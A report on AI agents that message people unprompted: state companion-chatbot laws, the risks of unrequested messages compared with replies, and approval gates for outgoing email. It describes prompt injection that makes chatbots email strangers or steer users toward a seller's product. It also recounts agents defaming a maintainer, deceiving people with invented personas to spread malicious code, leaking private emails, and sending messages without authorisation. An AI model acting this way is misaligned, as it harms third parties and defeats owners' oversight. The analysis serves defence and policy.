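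A harder problem is that an assistant gets no feedback when it stays silent. A user can reject a poor suggestion, but if the assistant says nothing, nobody learns whether help would have been welcome. An assistant that learns only from acceptances will tend to approach people who accept easily and may overlook others who would benefit more. Tang and colleagues add that persuasive default settings can produce a high acceptance rate, so the rate can't be used as a measure of benefit to the user.

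A September 2026 survey compares 13 representative studies and test collections, only two of which measured outcomes for real people. In the ProMemAssist study, 12 people used smart glasses for about an hour. SCALA gave 1,508 students an assistant for a semester, but by design it did not link their identities to their questions, so it could not follow anyone over time. None of the 13 can show whether people still welcome an assistant's messages after six months, or whether they have stopped reading them.

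Tang and colleagues suggest micro-randomised trials to fill this gap. Whenever a message might help but can safely be withheld, the system decides at random whether to send it. Researchers can then compare outcomes with and without a message. Companies could run such trials easily, since they already control when their bots send messages. But if they measured only whether people returned to the app, they would learn whether the messages raise use, not whether users are better off.

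### Outreach as care and as a way to raise use

This difference matters most for companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. Someone who told a companion on Sunday that she was dreading a hospital appointment might welcome a message on Tuesday asking how it went. Lonely people may also be the least likely to ask for company. In the findings of *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the Washington State Legislature accepts that companions may offer accessible emotional support but warns of emotional dependency, particularly among minors.

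Critics see messages that chatbots send first as a way to bring users back. *AI Chatbot Companions*, from the Center for Industry Self-Regulation, lists features that foster attachment or prolong engagement among the manipulative designs that new bills try to regulate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 1119* (2026) quotes a letter in which 42 state attorneys general objected to "manipulating users to increase retention".

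A company that cares about its users and one that only wants them back could both have a chatbot ask about the hospital appointment, so the wording of a message can't show which kind of company sent it. Their behaviour should differ when the user's interest and the company's diverge. A company that cared would have its chatbot sometimes suggest calling a friend instead, and send fewer messages as the user's life improved. Stopping after one ignored message, as Omni's bots had to, is weaker evidence of care, because pestering people who don't answer is also bad for business.

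The threshold formula can mislead in this case. A lonely user is likely to accept almost any friendly message, so an estimate of *p* based on acceptance will be high and the rule will favour sending. If the harm is a dependence that grows over months, it won't show up in the user's reaction to any single message. *F* should include that harm, but nobody yet knows how large it is.

Most of the available evidence concerns chatbots' replies. The California committee cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did. A single conversation with a flattering AI made participants less willing to repair a conflict, yet users of such systems came to trust them more and wanted to use them more. This is a good reason not to treat repeat use as proof of benefit, but it does not show what happens when a companion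 chatbot writes first. The two studies of real people in Tang and colleagues' survey don't show this either, because they involved smart glasses and a classroom.

### What state laws restrict

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that twelve US states had passed by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The duties described in the paper do not include a general ban on chatbots messaging users first.

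Several states instead use unprompted questions to decide which chatbots their laws cover, as MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains. Under the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), a system counts as a companion only if it remembers earlier conversations, keeps up a personal dialogue and asks unprompted questions about emotional topics. New York's definition also includes unprompted emotional questions. A company might avoid Oregon's law by building a companion that asks about feelings only after the user mentions them. The definition gives companies a reason to limit emotional outreach without prohibiting it.

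California's first companion law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Its definition of companion chatbots does not mention unprompted questions, and the committee's list of duties includes no limit on outreach. For users known to be minors, the law requires a break reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. This suits long sessions, but a bot that gets a child to chat for ten minutes, six times a day, would never trigger the reminder.

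Washington comes closest to restricting outreach itself. Its law and Oregon's both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. The House version of Washington's bill requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from using "manipulative engagement techniques" on minors. These include prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship and suggesting that the minor needs to return frequently. The National Law Review describes the enacted law in similar terms. The rule applies when the company knows that the user is a minor or aims the chatbot at minors.

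Oregon's restriction is narrower and applies when a minor tries to end a conversation, cut down their use or delete their account. The company must then take reasonable measures to stop its companion chatbot from sending unsolicited messages of simulated distress or loneliness. A cheerful message three days after an ordinary goodbye would not break this rule. Anyone who suffers a loss because a company breaks Oregon's law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

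Colorado's law requires reasonable measures against "a response that simulates emotional dependence" when the user is a minor. A court may have to decide whether a message that the chatbot sends first counts as a response.

On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed a second law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The version the committee analysed in July would have blocked push notifications to children during specified hours unless a parent changed the setting. It would also have required measures to stop companions from suggesting that a child needs to return often. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the signed law limits how long minors can use chatbots, but the article does not mention notifications. A curfew on notifications would be easier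 to enforce than a ban on manipulation, because a regulator would only have to check when a message arrived.

Suppose the Maestro of Movie Magic chatbot messages a 15-year-old at 11 p.m. to ask about her next movie night. Washington's rule might not apply, because an offer of film tips is not clearly an offer of companionship. Oregon's rule would not apply unless she had been trying to leave. The notification curfew in California's July version would block the message, regardless of its content, if 11 p.m. fell within the curfew hours.

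Adults have less protection than minors. Washington's rule against prompting users to return covers only minors, so a companion chatbot there could write every evening to a widower who lives alone, provided it disclosed that it was an AI. California's new law may help some adults indirectly, because companies must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

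## Why a message nobody asked for carries more risk than a reply

Most of the messages that caused trouble in these cases were unrequested. That doesn't prove such messages are riskier than replies, because people are more likely to complain about a message they didn't expect. The argument for treating them more strictly has five premises. Each is true of many messages but has exceptions, some of which are replies that did real harm.

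### A request shows that someone wants an answer

A woman who asks a painting firm for a price wants to hear from it. In the formula for choosing between sending and silence, a request like hers puts *p*, the probability that the user wants the message, close to 1. When an agent writes first, it often has only its own estimate of *p* to go on, and these estimates are often wrong. About a quarter of PRISM's offers were unwanted, although that agent had a detailed record of what its user was doing. The AI Village's agents knew far less about the strangers they emailed.

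A request shows only that the person wants an answer to their question, not that they want everything the agent includes in its reply. A request is also the most common evidence that someone wants a message, but not the only kind. For example, a passenger who gave an airline a phone number would almost certainly want to know that their flight was cancelled.

### The person who asked can spot a wrong answer

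Someone who asked a question knows what it was about and may notice when the answer doesn't fit. A stranger who receives a message they didn't ask for often lacks that background. For example, GiveDirectly could not have known from the AI Village's email that Heifer had declined to support the agents' tool.

Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada is strong evidence against the premise that unrequested messages carry more risk than replies. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 in total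 and applied within a week, but never got the refund. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. He also found that Moffatt had acted reasonably, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Business Law Today points out that this was not a court decision, but treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for their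 AI tools.

People usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so asking does little to protect them from a false one. Sometimes their background knowledge makes the false answer more convincing. In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI programming tool, found that it logged them out when they switched computers. One of them emailed the company, and its support bot replied that a policy limited each subscription to one device. No such policy existed, but it would have explained the logouts. Some users announced that they were cancelling before the company corrected the bot's answer and apologised.

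DutchNews' *Chatbots can't replace human customer service staff* (2025) reports that two Dutch regulators told companies to prevent misleading chatbot answers and to always let customers speak to an employee.

Someone who didn't ask for a message is sometimes the best judge of it. Rob Pike could check every claim about his career in the email that thanked him for it. Whether someone can spot a mistake depends on what they know about the subject, which may have little to do with who wrote first. But people who ask do have an advantage, because they know where the answer came from. Moffatt kept a screenshot and could go back to Air Canada with it.

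### A request limits the number of replies

An agent that only replies normally sends one message for each one it receives, but an agent that starts messages has no such limit. The AI Village's agents tried to send hundreds of emails in two weeks, and Chris Boyd's assistant sent hundreds of texts.

Agents that only answer messages don't always stop after one reply, though. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave, giving them their own email accounts, a group chat and remote computers. One agent was told to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept answering emails it had already answered because nobody had specified when to stop. The researchers first told it to work out its own way of tracking replies, and eventually restricted it to unread emails.

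The limit disappears if every reply counts as a new request. In another test, a researcher told two agents to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents continued for about an hour and designed a system for coordinating their work. They then shut down the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going.

The researcher set up this loop deliberately, so it doesn't show how often agents would fall into one by accident. In an earlier incident that looked like an endless loop, an owner panicked and shut down one of the agents, then learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages. Still, if two companies have agents that answer all incoming email, those agents could start a real loop by accident.

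Requests also don't limit how many people get the same wrong answer. If a chatbot misstates a refund policy, it may repeat the mistake to every customer who asks. Requests do keep the number of messages to each person low, provided that the software allows only one answer per message and doesn't treat another agent's automatic reply as a new question.

### Choosing the recipient and the moment adds two ways to go wrong

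An incoming message determines who should get the reply and roughly when, but an agent that writes first has to choose both the recipient and the time. Shutterfly sent a harmless message to the wrong people, and KFC sent an ordinary promotion on a very inappropriate day.

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance each of getting the wording wrong, picking the wrong recipient, and picking a bad time. A reply risks only the first mistake, because the request already sets the recipient and the time. If the mistakes are independent, 5% of the agent's replies will contain one, compared with 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of the messages it starts. In practice they probably aren't independent, since an agent that misunderstands whom to contact is also more likely to write the wrong thing. That would make the gap smaller but wouldn't eliminate it.

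Shapira and colleagues gave agents the names of other researchers in the lab and told them to email each one a greeting. Even in this easy task, some agents could not find the right address until the team stepped in.

Replies have a different problem with recipients, because the person who asks may have no right to the answer. One of the researchers asked an agent he did not own for a Social Security number contained in an email, and the agent refused. When he asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it, including the number, bank details and medical information. The owner in this test was fictional. In another test, an agent gave someone other than its owner a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him.

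### The cost falls on people who agreed to nothing

A customer chooses to use a support chatbot and hopes to get something out of it, while a stranger who receives an agent's email spends time on it mainly for somebody else's benefit. For example, Jeff Sebo had to look at each email the iLands agents sent him before he could tell that he didn't need it.

Replies can burden outsiders too. The people whose emails appeared in that list of 124 had not agreed to let the agent share them. Agreement can also be partial. A person who publishes a work address has accepted some unexpected email about their work, as Canada's anti-spam law recognises. Meta's Project Omni chatbots were meant to message users who had at least talked to them before.

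This premise therefore applies most strongly to first contact with a private person, and less to a message to an existing customer. It hardly applies when an assistant writes to its own owner, who can switch it off.

### Replies that reach somebody else

It is unsafe for a company to review only the messages its agent starts and let replies through, as the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire showed in 2026. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, explains that outsiders could get some customer-service chatbots to send deceptive emails to other people from the company's own address. De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in rewards for reporting flaws in such chatbots.

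When someone asks a company's chatbot to email another person, the software handles the email as a reply, because the chatbot is carrying out a request. But the recipient did not ask for the email and may never have had contact with the company before. The company did not authorise it either. Such an email is more dangerous than ordinary spam because it really does come from a company the recipient may trust.

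A message can therefore safely skip review as a reply only if the software has confirmed that it is going back to the person who asked. Heaton warns that a "from" address doesn't prove this, because people can forge it. A company could send copies of chats only to addresses that customers have already confirmed, and stop the chatbot from adding its own text to the copies.

Sometimes an outsider can send messages through a chatbot without tricking its language model. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-16774* describes a chatbot plug-in for WordPress websites that let anyone email any recipient from the site's domain, with no login or rate limit. Installing a newer version fixes the flaw.

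Personal assistants face a similar risk. MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023) warned that an attacker could hide instructions in an email to make the recipient's assistant write to the recipient's contacts. The assistant would be acting on an email that none of those contacts had sent.

### Outsiders who steer an agent's advice to its own user

An outsider can also manipulate what an agent recommends to its own user. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that helped users choose among three options, such as competing products. A seller controlled only some of the text about its own product and knew nothing about the user, but it could use that text to tell the agent to favour the product, connect it to the user's needs and offer help with the next step. The agent could already see the user's private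 information, so it supplied the personal reasons for choosing the product itself.

OpenAI's GPT-5 acted as the agent, and six language models played the user. Each user model was given 144 tasks per condition in each of three test environments. The table shows how often the user models chose the seller's product.

| Test environment | Without the seller's instructions | With the seller's instructions |
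|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% |

The personal reasons seem to have mattered most. In a follow-up test on 43 tasks, the simulated users accepted 55.8% of proposals that simply favoured the product. Making those proposals about twice as long raised acceptance only to 60.5%. The users accepted 90.7% of shorter proposals that correctly linked the product to their needs.

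Real people might respond differently from simulated ones. The product always met the user's basic requirements, so the test does not show that a seller could push a useless product. The users had also asked the agent to help with a decision, so its recommendation was partly an answer to a request.

Even so, the results weaken the idea that messages to an agent's own user need no checking. By default, OpenClaw reports its regular checks only to the owner. This protects outsiders, but it would not protect an owner whose agent had read a seller's instructions. The owner might not notice anything wrong, because the agent's recommendation could be accurate and relevant and still serve the seller.

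### Two agents that targeted people

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python tool for drawing charts. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib's code. Shambaugh rejected the change because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and he had set this task aside for beginners. Willison (2026) reported that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him.

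In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up, and later withdrew the article. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* notes that speaking out greatly harmed Shambaugh's privacy.

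The agent's comment with the link was a reply to Shambaugh's rejection, so a rule that exempted replies would have allowed it. The blog post itself was addressed to the public, and nobody had asked for it.

The other case happened during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models in July 2026. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

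In the most serious sequence, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, responded that the test conditions did not reflect ordinary use, according to Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026). That is a good reason not to treat 10 in 122 as an everyday rate. But the test shows that a model can start deceiving strangers to help with a task that has nothing to do with them.

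### The harm of a warning that never arrives

After the incident, AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users its agents had interacted with. Those users had not asked to hear from either organisation, but they had good reason to want the message. The best argument for letting agents write first is that people can't ask about a danger they haven't heard of, so the most useful warnings are often unsolicited.

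Suppose an agent handles bookings for a guesthouse. On Friday evening it learns that the boiler has failed, and a family with a baby is due the next morning. The owner isn't answering her phone. If the agent may only reply, the family will arrive at a cold house. A short message about the boiler would let them make other plans, and it would do little harm even if somebody fixed it overnight.

Complaint records will make silence look safer than it is, because a family that never got a warning may not know the agent could have sent one. The company or owner therefore has to look for missed warnings as well as unwanted messages.

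The guesthouse example is easy because the family has a booking, the message concerns it, and waiting would cause harm. The thank-you email to Pike met none of these conditions. But an agent may misjudge what counts as a warning, and a sales agent could describe almost any offer as urgent news. The owner would do better to list in advance the events that justify a message, much as the FCC's exemption for fraud alerts does for banks.

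Scammers also often disguise their messages as warnings. Someone who had just received a manipulative message from AISI's agent might well have distrusted another unexpected message about it. A notice through GitHub, where they already had an account, would probably have been easier to believe than an email from an unfamiliar address.

### Who decided, who could have stopped it and who can be found

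Replies and unrequested messages also differ in how easily the recipient can hold someone accountable.

| | Who decided to send it | Who could have stopped it | Whom the recipient could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's wrong answer | The chatbot, after Moffatt asked | Air Canada | Air Canada |
| A deceptive email sent through a company's chatbot | The outsider | The company | The company, but probably not the outsider |
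| The thank-you email to Rob Pike | The agent, pursuing AI Digest's goal | AI Digest | AI Digest, with some effort |
| The attack on Shambaugh | The agent, according to its operator | The operator | Nobody by name |
| The messages in AISI's test | The agent | AISI | Nobody, until AISI came forward |

When an agent writes first, no person may have decided to send that message. The FCC determines who sent a text partly by looking at who chose the recipients and the timing, but in the last three cases the agent chose both. Asking who could have stopped the message is more useful, because somebody set up the agent and gave it the means to send.

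MJ Rathbun's operator has apologised and says he neither commissioned the attack on Shambaugh nor read it before it appeared, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Even if this is true, he chose to run an agent that could publish an attack without anyone reading it first.

Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference whether a person prompted the post, because either way one person with a hundred agents could now attack thousands of people this way. He is right about the danger, but whether a person prompted the post does matter for blame, since ordering an attack is worse than failing to prevent one.

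AISI accepted that it could have done more. It had not told the agents to avoid contacting people, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when a general security system flagged unusual traffic, and staff ended all the runs within an hour.

When a reply causes harm, it can be harder to say who is to blame than who could have prevented it. Shapira and colleagues leave open who is responsible when an agent gives private emails to someone who asks for them. It could be the person who asked or whoever built the agent without adequate safeguards.

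The responsible party is usually easier to find after a reply than after an unrequested message. Moffatt had gone to Air Canada's website, so he knew whom to complain to. The recipient of an unrequested message has to rely on what the sender discloses. AISI's agent used fake identities, and MJ Rathbun had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine. Shambaugh wrote that there was "zero traceability". The operator later came forward, but anonymously, according to Shambaugh.

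The legal argument that worked for Moffatt would not help Shambaugh. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer, and that he had lost money by relying on its answer. Shambaugh was not the operator's customer and had not relied on anything in the post. He might have a defamation claim, but he would first need to find out whom to sue.

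## Approval before sending

MJ Rathbun's operator says he did not read the attack on Scott Shambaugh before it appeared. An approval step would have held the post until he agreed to publish it. Such a step fails if the agent has another way to send, or if the reviewer approves messages without noticing what is wrong with them. Software can block the other routes, but catching bad messages still depends on the reviewer reading carefully.

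### How the step works

Suppose the bakery that supplies a caterer cancels, and she asks her agent to find bread for Saturday. The agent picks another bakery and drafts an email ordering 80 rolls. It saves the draft with a tool that can't send anything. A separate program, which the agent can't change, holds the password to her email account and sends only what she has approved. If the agent could also open her webmail in a browser, it could bypass the program, so she has to block that route too.

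The program shows the user the email's whole text, any attachments, the account it will be sent from and every recipient's full address. The user needs the full addresses because an agent can confuse two people called Sam. The sending account matters because an order from the user's business address may commit the business to the purchase.

She also needs to know why the agent wants to send the email. The program should show her the request she made and any incoming message that the draft answers, both taken from its records. The agent's explanation is less reliable, and people can fall for a persuasive one. Models can too. Anthropic uses a second model to check the actions of Claude Code, its programming agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checker never sees the agent's own comments, because the agent might talk it into a bad decision.

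When the caterer approves the email, the program sends exactly that text to exactly that address, once. If the agent changes 80 rolls to 800 or copies in somebody else, it needs a new approval. Because each approval works only once, a faulty loop can't send the same order 500 times.

If she doesn't answer, the program sends nothing, and the draft expires before the order would become useless. A program that treated silence as consent would send messages she hadn't read whenever she was busy. But urgent warnings, such as the guesthouse's message about its broken boiler, also have to wait for approval. An owner can reduce this problem by approving the wording for a few emergencies in advance.

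### Telling the agent to ask first

An owner can instead instruct the agent to ask before it sends anything. The agent then decides whether to ask, and nothing stops it from sending without approval. It may lose the instruction, as Summer Yue's agent apparently did, or remember it but wrongly conclude that it doesn't apply to a particular message.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how much such an instruction helps. OpenAI gave several models tasks in realistic workplace applications, including email and messaging. The instructions were often ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task had a safe solution. In some runs, the models also received a confirmation policy, which specified when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before sending certain messages. The table shows how often each model communicated with outsiders without authorisation.

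| | Without the confirmation policy | With the confirmation policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.9% | 8.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped the older models considerably, but GPT-5.6 Sol still sent something it shouldn't have in about one in 12 tests. Astra did much better even without the policy, probably because OpenAI had trained it to be careful with actions that have serious consequences. OpenAI made the tests deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

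These figures are only indirect evidence of how often a model asks when it should. They count unauthorised messages, not requests for permission, so a model that asked before doing anything could score perfectly and still be exhausting to use.

The system card also covers dots, always-on agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, which can follow up by email, text message and Slack and have their own confirmation policy. In one test, a dot worked through a series of tasks, and what it was allowed to do often changed without the user saying so. It overstepped moderately, for example by carrying information from one task into another, in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. None of the oversteps was severe. In another test, dots responded correctly in all 17 cases where a permission changed explicitly. An agent that runs for weeks is therefore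 safer if its owner states the limits of each new task than if it has to infer them.

### What current assistants do before sending

ChatGPT users can connect apps such as Gmail and choose what ChatGPT may do in them without asking. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels: ask before everything, read without asking, take low-risk actions without asking, or do anything the app supports. Users can't set the last level for the whole account, but they may be able to choose it for a single app.

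OpenAI gives sending an email as an example of an action that may need extra review, so it may still trigger an approval request at the low-risk level. ChatGPT then shows a card describing the app and the proposed action. The user can refuse, approve that one action or, in some cases, choose "Always allow". Members of company-managed workspaces don't get that last option. A user who can't see the recipient and full text should refuse and ask for them, because a description isn't enough to justify approving an email.

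Scheduled tasks follow similar rules, although the user may not be there to answer. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, sending a message may require approval, and if it does, the task pauses until the user has reviewed it. This is the right default, because the message isn't sent if the user doesn't respond. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks*, a guide for developers, relies instead on an instruction to prepare notes for the day's meetings "without sending messages or changing events". A user who copies it should also check that the app's permissions don't allow sending.

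Work, an assistant from the French company Mistral AI, normally asks before sending an email. Mistral's *Schedule tasks* tells users to choose "Always allow" in advance if they want a scheduled task to send something while they are away. The user then approves a kind of action without seeing any of the messages. Mistral recommends using unattended tasks mainly for reading and summarising. For live tasks, Mistral's *Safety and approvals* advises checking the recipients, subject, content and destination before continuing, and warns that the stop button may not work in time.

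In March 2026, Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* advised against scheduling anything important or sensitive. It warned that users might be unable to stop an unintended task while offline. It also said that some tasks in a live web browser might need confirmation, so users can't count on being asked to approve an email before it is sent.

Anthropic's Claude became able to send email through Gmail in the summer of 2026. According to an Anthropic support page that 9to5Google quoted in August, Claude asks by default before it sends, replies to or forwards an email. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* described the same default in September and noted that users can change it.

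In late October, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several paid plans. In auto mode, an automated check, rather than the user, reviews Claude's actions, allowing those it classifies as safe and blocking risky ones. Owners who want to read every email before it is sent should therefore check their settings, since descriptions from the summer may be out of date. A setting can make Claude always ask before using a particular tool in a connected app. An organisation can also let Claude search email but block it from sending any.

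Automatic approval is the default in the newer version of the side panel in Claude's browser extension, but Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* advises users to stay close or consider approving actions manually when Claude is dealing with money, important files or "messages sent as you". In shared channels, Claude asks the owner of a connected account before it starts using that account, according to Anthropic's *Personal connectors*. Only the owner can see the prompt. The owner is a sensible reviewer because the messages may go out under their name.

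### What people do with approval requests

Most of the evidence on how people use approval steps comes from Claude Code, which until August 2026 normally asked programmers before it ran commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. But when Claude Code showed users a plan for a piece of work, they rejected it 39% of the time.

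At some point, 62% of users had either turned off all of Claude Code's permission requests or told it not to ask again about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with every permission request turned off.

People also ask for fewer checks as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* summarises an Anthropic study from February 2026, which found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic saw this as trust building gradually. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of the study, adds that Claude Code started out asking about every action, so part of the change may be users adjusting it to their preferences.

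gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that the same study found 73% of actions were supervised and only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, someone who had to approve every action would see about 124 reversible actions for each irreversible one, and could easily stop paying attention. An email can't be undone once its recipient has read it, so a gate that covers only messages should produce far fewer requests than one that covers every command.

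### A test with a planted danger

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

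The testers refused 143 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that it missed, so having both review every command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

People seemed to pay less attention as the requests accumulated. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Asking less often might help, but people refused too few dangerous commands even early on.

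Owners checking their own email would probably do better than the people in this test. The testers were working on projects that weren't theirs, so a disaster would not have hurt them, whereas an owner has to deal with the consequences of a bad email. They were also reading computer commands rather than plain language. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing human approval with its own automated check.

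Mistakes in emails can be harder to spot than a command that deletes files. An invented endorsement looks just like a real one, and Amazon's reviewers probably missed many faulty advertisements even though the ads were in plain language.

The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more with a proposal they can understand and change. It doesn't prove that they review plans better. Programmers may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, but they have little reason to prefer an alternative to a routine command.

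Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different kinds of work.

### What a 97% approval rate can hide

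A high approval rate can mean that the agent writes good drafts or that the reviewer isn't reading them. Suppose two owners each approve 97 of 100 drafts, and neither rejects a good one.

| | Careful owner | Inattentive owner |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts among the 100 | 3 | 20 |
| Bad drafts rejected | 3 | 3 |
| Drafts approved | 97 | 97 |
| Bad messages sent | 0 | 17 |

The rise from 93% to 97% in Claude Code is just as ambiguous. The models may have improved, or users may have become less careful, and Anthropic may not have measured both figures exactly the same way.

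The person running the gate can distinguish between these explanations by occasionally planting a draft with a known mistake and recording whether the reviewer stops it. If the reviewer catches 15% of the planted mistakes and rejects 3% of the agent's real drafts, then about 20% of the real drafts are probably bad, because 15% of 20% is 3%. This estimate assumes that the reviewer rejects only bad drafts and that the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as the real ones.

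The mistakes in planted drafts should resemble those that agents actually make, such as a wrong recipient, an invented testimonial or an unauthorised discount, because a reviewer who catches misspelt names may still miss these. The program must discard every planted draft, even if the reviewer approves it, so that nobody receives one.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches errors. If a reviewer catches 17 of 20 planted errors, the observed rate is 85%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 64% to 95%. One person with a personal assistant might need months to collect 20 results without filling the queue with planted errors, while a company with several reviewers could do it in a week.

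Reviewers should know that some drafts contain planted errors, but not which ones. Knowing this would probably make them read more carefully, which would improve the gate but make the test a less accurate measure of how they read before.

### Who should review

The account owner usually knows the most about the situation. A caterer, for example, knows right away that she needs 80 rolls, not 800, and that the bakery's owner is her former business partner. But she is busy and wants the job done. An owner may also overestimate how welcome the message will be, as AI Digest did with the emails its agents sent to strangers.

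A colleague may judge the message better because they have less to gain from sending it. But they may not know what the owner has already promised a customer, and they would have to read messages the customer meant for someone else. Review by a colleague suits a company's shared sales account better than a personal inbox.

In Anthropic's experiment, a second model checking the first had the same catch rate however long the session had lasted. It did less well in an earlier test on real mistakes, where it missed 17% of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The checking model wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

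In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It might treat approval of one action as covering a similar one later. A model reviewing emails could likewise take the instruction "keep the client updated" as approval for a message about a delay that the owner wanted to explain by phone. OpenAI found a similar weakness when it tested the second model that reviews some of the actions of dots. That model performed well overall but slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised something.

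Anthropic's checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the web pages, files or emails that the agent has read. This protects it from malicious instructions in them. But such a checker couldn't have caught the AI Village agents' false claim that Heifer had endorsed their tool, because Heifer's refusal was in an incoming email. A model that checks messages for accuracy needs access to the relevant correspondence, so it also needs some protection against instructions hidden there.

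A second model also can't be held responsible for the message. The owner is usually still responsible for an email that two models got wrong, so it makes sense to have the second model check every message and pass doubtful cases to a person. Similarly, Claude Code goes back to asking the user once its checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session.

### Approving only some messages

The main objection to approval is that it removes much of the benefit of delegating. OpenAI made this argument when it introduced a second model to review Codex, its programming agent. It wrote that a team of agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for permission. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

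The objection is weaker for messages than for commands, because an agent may run hundreds of commands for every email it writes. If an agent drafts 40 emails a day and its owner needs 30 seconds to check each one, she spends 20 minutes on approvals. Writing them herself at four minutes each would take 2 hours and 40 minutes, so she still saves most of that time. She saves much less if the emails are so short that she could write them almost as quickly as she checks them, or if she has to look up facts to check them. Approval also prevents the agent from answering customers while she sleeps.

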